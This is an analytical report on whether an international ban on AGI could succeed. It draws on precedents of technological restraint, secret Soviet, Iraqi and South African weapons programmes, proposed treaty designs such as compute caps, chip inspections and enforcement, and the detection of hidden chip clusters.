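But norms can weaken quickly. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

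The group's main doubt about its examples is whether anyone could have captured the value. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions to humanity, but whoever did it could not charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists many cases that the group has not investigated, including airships and the genetic engineering of humans. Because the researchers were looking for restraint and chose promising examples, their search can't show how common restraint is. But a few real cases would be enough to show that people do not always build what is useful and possible.

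### Counting only what people built

The belief that people build everything useful comes largely from overlooking the technologies they abandoned. Museums and histories are full of inventions that exist, whereas an abandoned project may be recorded only in an archive. Suppose that people built 80 out of 100 useful and feasible technologies and gave up the other 20. If historians describe all 80 but only two of the abandoned ones, a reader will conclude that people build 98 per cent of the useful technologies they can (80 out of 82).

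Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes this point in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He adds that people often explain restraint away afterwards by assuming the technology would never have worked. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need analysis.

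A list like this can also overestimate how often people refuse a technology they want, because it may count products that failed for other reasons. Maas includes the electric cars of the 1900s, which he says lost to petrol cars partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. But batteries of the time were heavy and gave a short range, so many drivers may have chosen petrol cars because they were better.

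### How AI compares

Five features help to compare the cases: commercial value, military value, the cost of entry, how visible a breach would be, and whether people had a substitute. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Cost of entry | Visibility of a breach | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High | Some | Low | Low | Few |
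| Human cloning | Low | Almost none | Moderate | Low | IVF, donors |
| Embryo editing | Moderate, rising | Low | Moderate | Low | Embryo testing, for most couples |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Uncertain | High | Low | Synthetic mirror molecules |
| US nuclear power | High | Low | Very high | Very high | Coal and gas |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High, but may fall | Mixed | Narrow AI and existing models, for some uses |

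The technologies that people did without for decades had little military value and a decent substitute, though mirror bacteria are too recent to judge. Recombinant DNA had few substitutes and some military value, since the Soviet Union later used it in a secret weapons programme, and its moratorium ended within a year. Neither commercial value alone nor visibility explains the pattern, because nuclear power had plenty of commercial value and a cloned or edited baby would be easy to hide. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but military value and the lack of a substitute seem to have mattered most, and both make AI harder to give up. Narrow AI might satisfy a hospital or a bank, but a government that fears a rival's AGI has no obvious substitute for its own.

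The cost of entry seems to make AI easier to stop, at least for now, because a leading model still costs far more than a fertility clinic. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Visibility is harder to judge because, as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, while a half-built reactor is easy to recognise.

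Barnett thinks these precedents are weak evidence that AI can be stopped, because AI is so valuable. He suggests that a country that broke an agreement not to develop it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, which bring a country far less. (But they have never treated tax havens as a threat to their survival, and they might treat a rival's AGI as one.) Maas is more hopeful about restraint in general, but he notes that it has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it.

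The opposite reading is that people claimed enormous value for the other technologies too. AI Impacts estimated in 2023 that the benefits of geoengineering would be ten to a hundred times the roughly $100 billion a year that investors were then putting into AI. Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She also argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers has no value to them, so they have no economic reason to build it unless they misjudge the danger.

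The claimed value of a technology is therefore a poor guide to whether people will resist developing it. Who would receive the money and whether those people believe the warnings matter more. AI is much harder to resist than geoengineering in the first respect, because companies and their investors can keep a large share of what it earns.

AI also leaves less room for failure. Opponents of nuclear power can tolerate a few reactors, and the ban on editing embryos stayed in place after He Jiankui violated it. A ban on AGI that worked equally well might let one system through, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

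The mirror-life scientists are the most encouraging precedent, because they examined the risks themselves and then gave up something they had wanted to build. But they did so at least a decade before anyone could build it, when they had no product or customers to lose.

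## Secret weapons programmes under earlier bans

Few people have tried very hard to clone a human or build a mirror bacterium. Governments have wanted weapons much more, and some have kept developing them in secret after promising not to. These programmes are the closest evidence we have of how a state might cheat on an AGI ban. We know only about the ones that were exposed or confessed to, so we cannot tell how many others, if any, stayed secret.

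### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Britain's draft included verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text, according to slides on the programme's history from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Members therefore had no right to inspect one another's laboratories. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the states that formally look after a treaty.

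The Soviet Union was expanding a weapons programme that dated from 1928 at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian biotechnology organisation. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites Biopreparat's former deputy chief as saying that the whole programme had about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff by the late 1980s. Ken Alibek, who held that post, gave compatible figures in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999). He said that he was responsible for about 32,000 people and that Biopreparat made up over half of the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives figures for Biopreparat and the defence and agriculture ministries that add up to about 65,000. All these numbers are estimates, and several probably come from the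 same few defectors.

Most of those people did not officially know what they were working on. At one large institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance for the offensive work, according to CISSM, though one senior scientist later said anybody could have guessed.

Western governments had clues about the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American diplomats protested six or seven times over the following years. But Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence analyst, says in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) that after 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and paid attention only to nuclear weapons. He says experts did not persuade their own governments that the programme was real until 1989–1991.

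Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, changed their minds when he defected to Britain in October 1989. If the staff had averaged only half its peak, or 30,000 people, over the 17 years since the signing, the programme had used about half a million person-years of work before anyone so senior defected.

The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after it was exposed. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes Soviet documents in which officials decided to continue the cover-up. That August, the foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Western experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin, the president of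 Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop.

In September 1992 Russia promised to let American and British experts into its military institutes, but it never did, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive. Outsiders still don't know what those institutes have done since.

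The Soviet Union kept a stockpile of banned weapons throughout its time under the Biological Weapons Convention, but according to CISSM, all of them used agents from before the convention. Newer, genetically engineered agents were ready by about 1990, but the Soviet Union collapsed before producing any for the stockpile.

No outsider has established how the Soviet military meant to use these weapons. Zilinskas thinks the programme existed partly because Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that promising weapons was the surest way to get it. A state might therefore break a ban because ambitious researchers had influential friends, even if the country gained little from it.

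The lack of inspections also meant that states obeying a ban could not prove it. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. When Soviet officials toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB went on telling Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing.

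Some evidence suggests that inspections would have made a difference. The convention alone had not prompted Soviet leaders to plan the destruction of their biological stockpile, but by November 1986 they were discussing a timetable because they were negotiating a separate treaty on chemical weapons and expected foreign inspectors to visit. The military then won repeated extensions, and advanced research never stopped.

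### Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites, install seals and cameras, and check the operators' records. They also compare how much nuclear material should be there with how much is.

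Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a much larger nuclear weapons programme at sites it did not declare. The programme employed several thousand people and lasted about ten years. The inspection system largely missed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). The rest of the world learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

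Iraq never got a bomb, partly through luck. The inspectors later concluded that its own plants had made no more than a few grams of weapons-grade material, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that the inspectors were already monitoring, but the war interrupted it. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, he might have had a bomb within a few years.

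Iraq also had a secret biological weapons programme. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but not ratified it, and no inspectors were checking for biological weapons. Davis reports that, by Iraq's own account, it had missiles with biological warheads ready for use by the end of 1990. In the same decade, it failed to obtain a nuclear weapon, which inspectors were supposed to prevent. Inspection doesn't fully explain the difference, since biological weapons are also much easier to make than nuclear ones.

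Governments can also wrongly conclude that a banned programme still exists, as later happened with Iraq. Iraq had lied so often that its denials were worthless, and in 1999 Davis wrote that UN inspectors had no confidence it had abandoned biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, largely because they believed Iraq still had forbidden weapons, and then found no stockpiles. If governments enforced a ban on AGI by threatening force, a similar mistake could start a war over a project that did not exist.

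### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, and had begun a seventh. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not violate it. The programme is evidence of what a fairly small economy under sanctions can build in secret, but not of whether countries cheat on treaties they have joined.

Other governments had strong suspicions. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure, but it had its first bomb about two years later.

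President F. W. de Klerk had the bombs dismantled as the Cold War and white rule were coming to an end. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, about 14 years after the first was built. Inspectors went through the production records and found his account consistent with the material that remained. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

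| Programme | Treaty obligation | Time hidden | How outsiders learned of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, without inspections | 17–18 years | A defector | Kept a stockpile |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Yes, with inspections of declared sites | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war | No bomb |
| South African nuclear weapons | None until 1991 | About 14 years after the first bomb | The president announced it | Six bombs, later dismantled |

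### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and Allison and Herzog count nine today.

The treaty is only partly responsible for this. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and the estimates behind such warnings counted countries that *could* build a bomb, many of which had little wish to. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes.

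Physical constraints also make secret nuclear weapons programmes easier to detect. Allison and Herzog explain that a state can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, where it is hard to spot, but first needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Making this material usually takes large plants or leaves detectable traces, so inspectors concentrate on it. Biological weapons programmes have no such bottleneck. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created one.

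After the failure in Iraq, the atomic agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that agree to it. The agency's board has found six members in breach of their obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Of these, only North Korea has built a bomb.

North Korea shows that inspection can expose a secret weapons programme without stopping it. In the early 1990s, inspectors found discrepancies in the country's declarations about its plutonium. Governments negotiated, imposed sanctions and negotiated again, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, well over ten years after the first warning.

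People who think a ban on AGI would fail draw mainly on the Soviet case. They conclude that great powers cheat in secret when the prize is large enough, and that signing a treaty may even help them by putting rivals off their guard. The Soviet case supports the second conclusion. The first is too strong, since there is no comparable evidence against Britain and the United States, the other two depositaries (the countries that looked after the treaty), though confirmed cheating by even one of the three is serious.

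The nuclear record gives more reason for hope. Despite some serious cheating, inspectors, defectors and the difficulty of making fissile material have kept the number of nuclear-armed states far below what people feared. The better guide to AI depends on whether AI development is more like a uranium plant or a vaccine factory. Daley places it in between, since a big cluster of chips is easy to see but can do both permitted and forbidden work.

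### A few breaches or none

Even the nuclear record is less encouraging for an AGI ban than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to limit the spread of weapons that already exist, so if one more country gets the bomb, the treaty has suffered a setback but its other members carry on. A ban on AGI would be meant to stop the first AGI from being built, so a single secret programme that succeeded would defeat it.

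Suppose 185 countries promise not to build something, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of secretly building it in any year. Over 20 years that gives 3.7 breaches on average (185 × 0.001 × 20). That would be a success for a treaty meant to limit spread, since about 181 countries would have kept their promise. But the chance that *no* country breaks its promise is about 2.5 per cent, so a treaty meant to stop anyone from ever building it would almost certainly fail.

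The risk of a breach depends heavily on how many countries could build AGI. If only ten could, the same 0.1 per cent annual chance for each would give an 18 per cent chance of a breach within 20 years. Keeping the number of such countries small may strengthen a ban as much as making each country more trustworthy.

In the treaty's 56 years, one member, North Korea, has gone on to build a bomb, a rate of about 1.8 per cent a year. A ban on AGI that failed at that rate would have a 30 per cent chance of a breach within 20 years and about a five in six chance within a century. A rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low. The rate also leaves out India, Pakistan and South Africa, which built their first bombs after 1970 without having joined. A ban on AGI would have to stop countries like those too. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development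 of Superintelligence?*, argues for a worldwide treaty because he thinks superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

A ban on creating something for the first time also leaves little room to learn from failure. According to Allison and Herzog, the big improvements in nuclear detection came after crises, as when the Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's programme. Inspectors could recover from missing that programme because the world already lived with nuclear weapons and Iraq had not yet built a bomb. If they discovered an AGI project only after someone had trained and copied the system, they would have what Daley calls "information, not a warning", because it would be too late to prevent the system's creation.

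One difference makes AGI easier to prevent than this comparison suggests. Scher points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. The Soviet leaders did not fear their own stockpile in this way. But as with Grace's similar argument about AI's makers, this fear restrains only those who accept the danger, and governments that don't accept it are the most likely to cheat.

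The other difference is that every secret programme described here copied earlier work. By the time Iraq and South Africa started, other countries had shown that a nuclear bomb works and had published much of the science. Soviet biologists also drew on published American research. Whoever builds the first AGI will have no example to follow, and if they worked in secret, they would have fewer people to consult and could not publish their results openly.

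The atomic bomb is the one great weapon that a government did invent in secret. The Manhattan Project took roughly three years and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It had the full resources of the United States in wartime, and no treaty banned it. The project stayed secret from the public and from Germany, but Soviet spies had infiltrated it well before the first test. A covert AGI project would start much closer to its goal than the physicists of 1942 did, because it could build on today's models and many people already know how to train them.

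## What a ban on AI development would have to control

People who design bans on AI look for something as essential to AI as uranium or plutonium is to a bomb, and most of them choose chips. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives four reasons: frontier models need huge amounts of computing, the data centres that supply it are large enough to detect, governments can withhold chips more easily than data or algorithms, and computing can be measured.

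The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence stopped, has drafted a fifteen-article treaty based on this idea. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an indefinite halt that could last for decades and would begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They describe their numerical limits as best guesses.

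### Who has to join

If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues expect that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American leaders in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates date from 2025 and cover the time until another developer reaches the point where the leaders stopped. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, though nobody knows how much.

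A follower might also slow down after catching up, because it would no longer have a stronger model to distil. But American researchers who lost their jobs could take their skills to a country that had not stopped.

The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership but gives control to the United States and China, which are at first the only members of its Executive Council. The council acts by consensus. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions if necessary. Countries that refused to join could not normally buy AI chips. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its political status is disputed. A ban on AI could copy how nuclear inspections work there. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors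 under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Requiring consensus would let either country block a tighter training limit that the inspectors thought necessary. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

### How much training to allow

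The draft limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval.

This limit is low. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents working at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

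In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a starting cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. He would also cap how fast a model may run at 10²⁰ FLOP a second, roughly the full capacity of 100,000 H100s. He intends these caps to prevent superintelligence and accepts that they are unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless governments set them quite low.

Aguirre relies mainly on liability and licensing to prevent AGI. A developer whose system was highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had not been careless, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. A system that lacked at least one of these properties could qualify for lighter treatment. The risk of financial ruin might well deter a company, but would do little to deter a government building AGI for itself.

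A limit on training also doesn't stop people from using existing models to do AI research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in August 2025, they thought existing models were probably not good enough at research for this to matter much, but models have become more capable since. If today's models can make substantial progress in AI research, inspectors will also have to check what people use them for, which requires more invasive monitoring.

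### Bringing the chips under watch

A limit on training needs inspectors who know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have anything to declare. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (They assume a faster, less precise number format than the one behind the seven-hour figure.)

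Someone evading the ban could put 16 chips in each of a hundred buildings and connect them. On the same assumptions, the 1,600 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The draft therefore treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and forbids research on spreading training across many unmonitored sites.

Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would watch through cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow cables between the chips. Chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow connections can make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still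 could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Aguirre wants the chips themselves to do more of this work. A chip could check its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a certain amount of computing until it received a new licence. Many phones already have similar features to stop thieves from using them, and he thinks current AI chips have enough of the necessary hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more doubtful, and expect chips that can resist a competent state to take another two to five years to develop. They disagree mostly about the adversary, which for an AI chip might be a government with its own laboratories rather than a thief.

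*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also argues that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The paper is much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because few armies would let a rival examine their weapons.

### Which research to forbid

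Better methods could make up for a cap on training, so the draft also restricts research on more powerful or cheaper ways to train general AI, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Work on a particular use, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. The treaty's technical body would have to draw that line, and Kurzweil's point about entanglement suggests that this would often be hard.

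Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay them to do other work. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

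Restrictions on research would face legal challenges, at least in the United States. Since 1946 American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question in a much larger field.

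Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the objection, which Hodak also made, that enforcement would require watching everybody. The response is convincing for chips, since almost nobody owns 16 H100s. The objection is stronger against the restrictions on research, because those affect what people may study and publish. A small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would also be much harder to monitor than a data centre.

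### What happens to violators

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days or request an inspection of a particular site. Once the Executive Council approved, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Each country's intelligence services would still watch the other, and a veto would look suspicious, but neither can replace an on-site inspection.

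Punishments would normally start with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries outside the agreement would face the same punishments. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

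A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse, and sanctions might not stop it, since they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Threats of force are most believable against weak countries. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the two countries with the best chance of building AGI would have the least reason to fear an attack.

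### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario called Plan A that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would slow AI development rather than ban it, but it would need many of the same controls.

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the deal would forbid the rapid progress that could come from AI systems doing AI research. Developers would have to publish what they did in their leading training centres, and companies in several countries would reach similar levels, so that nobody had an overwhelming lead. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so each could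 destroy the other's chips without attacking the other's territory. Each side's chips would stop working unless the other side kept sending them permission to run.

Monitoring would be cheap if it worked. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the interview, report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. But Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own account, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet and core work on inspections has not started or is behind schedule. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, says Plan A has no real procedure for making decisions. The institute's draft does have one, though it gives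 two rival governments a veto.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt until superintelligence is safe | No superintelligence or full AGI unless people can control it | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| Main limit | 10²⁴ FLOP for training | 10²⁷ FLOP in total, 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Dangerous new methods |
| AI chips | Modest growth, under inspection | Built-in controls | About 10,000 times more computing by 2040, under inspection |
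| Research | Ban on work towards more capable general AI | Licences, stricter for more capable systems | Public, with a ban on using dangerous results |
| Last resort | Sabotage or military force | Courts and remote shutdown | Destruction of data centres |

### Keeping the chips or dismantling the industry

All three proposals leave the world with a large stock of AI chips. This shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country needs to reach the forbidden capability once it openly abandons the agreement. Suppose the forbidden system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the country already knows how to build it, and its chips run at 40 per cent of full speed.

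| Chips available (H100-equivalents) | Time to train the system |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 days |
| 1 million | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 8 years |

Experiments and mistakes would add to these times. A country with no chips and no chip industry would have to build both first, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more.

A breakout time is long enough only if other governments can respond before it runs out. If they needed six months to notice a violation, agree on what to do and act, a country with a million chips would finish well before they did, though one with 100,000 chips probably would not. Leaving the chips in place therefore works only if other governments can act within weeks.

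Dismantling the industry would have far greater downsides. People would lose the AI services that run on these chips, including harmless ones, and governments would have to compensate the owners or take their property by force. Factories that make AI chips may also make chips for phones, so inspectors would have to stay even if the factories stopped making AI chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that the longer breakout time would justify these downsides if inspectors can track the chips. They also think countries would more readily sign a treaty that lets them keep their chips.

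Governments could also end production of AI chips and let existing ones wear out. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed or were retired each year, a stock of one million would fall to about 107,000 in ten years, and the breakout time in the example would rise from 29 days to nearly nine months. This would be less disruptive than destroying all the chips at once. But any chips a country had hidden would become more valuable as other countries' chips wore out, so the ban would still need inspectors.

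The best choice depends on how long the ban has to last. A government that hopes to resume development in ten years has good reason to keep the industry. If the ban is meant to last a century, keeping the industry looks much riskier, because every government in that time would inherit the means to break out of the ban in a month.

### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make its own failure much more dangerous, because it restrains software while the world keeps building chips. By his reading, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. All that capacity would be available for AI research if the deal collapsed.

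The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033, because a hundredfold increase in computing would make it about 25 times faster. By 2040, a ten-thousandfold increase would make it about 600 times faster, and it would take less than a day. A defector could also start using all the published methods that regulators had forbidden.

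These speeds are probably exaggerated. A reply to the LessWrong version of Davidson's post points out that research needs more than computing. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, a thousand times more chips will not produce it on the first day. But even a month could be too short for governments to react.

Plan A relies on each side to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats, and Davidson doubts that either would. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking, but under Plan A it would discourage the victim from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would probably lose its own.

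China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps a protected reserve. Davidson calculates that if only the reserves survived, China would go from having about half as much computing as the United States to about a tenth as much. A Chinese leader might decide to join the race instead.

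Davidson would instead start by stopping the growth of hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments could always build more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy a huge industry once they depended on it. His version also has drawbacks, because new software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and he thinks large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that do not. He is sympathetic to Plan A overall and unsure which order is safer.

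His objection applies less strongly to the institute's draft, which restricts software and hardware together. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. But existing chips would remain if the treaty failed.

### A few chip suppliers

Controlling chips is practical mainly because few companies can make them. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips used a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. Only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and two or three companies made most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore have counted most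 new AI chips as they were made.

The draft is meant to keep it this way. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but selling chip-making equipment would require the consent of both the United States and China. Chips wear out in a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones after its owner has left the treaty. The ban on research into better chip-making has the same purpose, though it could also slow improvements in other electronics.

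The most likely way for this dependence to end is for China to build a complete supply chain of its own. It already makes some notable AI chips, and American export controls give it a strong reason to make more. If China joined the treaty, its factories would need inspectors too, which would add work but not create a fundamental problem. If it stayed out, its factories could supply anyone who wanted to break the ban.

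A complete Chinese chip industry would also weaken the threat of cutting off a member's chip supply. Today the United States and its allies can cut off almost any country, but they could not cut off one that made its own chips or bought them from China.

Better methods could have a similar effect if they let people train dangerous systems on older or more ordinary chips, which many more factories can make. Aguirre expects caps on computing to become harder to maintain as hardware improves, because the same amount of computing will fit into smaller clusters and eventually perhaps a single chip. Inspectors who knew about every large data centre could then still miss a smaller machine that exceeded the cap.

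## Whether a secret AI project would be found

How easily inspectors could find a secret AI project depends on its size. They would have a good chance of finding a large data centre. A small one is harder to find because it looks much like any other commercial building. A few researchers who need hardly any chips may leave almost nothing to see from outside, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on people who know about the project and are willing to talk.

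### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. Inspectors have to stop owners from using monitored chips for forbidden work, make sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody declared.

As a crude but dependable fallback, governments can cut the power to monitored data centres and halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. Neither measure would stop a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

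Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first if the training compute needed for a dangerous system falls. A hidden site with a hundred chips is far harder to tell from its neighbours than one with a hundred thousand, and many more buildings could contain it. The number of chips needed for a violation doesn't affect how well inspectors can watch a monitored chip. People designing agreements have given the detection of hidden sites less attention than the control of known chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two, including Aguirre's, had no measures for detecting hidden chips.

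If governments really control all new chips, the search for hidden ones only has to last so long, because nobody can add to a hidden stock after the ban begins and the chips in it gradually wear out.

### Tracing the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It has identified the buildings that hold about 3 million of them, or 15 per cent, though it looked only for the largest sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

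Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is probably too high, because many chips without a known owner may belong to ordinary firms and universities that nobody has looked into. Inspectors would also have access to private sales records, whereas Epoch AI works largely from public sources. But a company's name on an invoice does not show where the chips are now.

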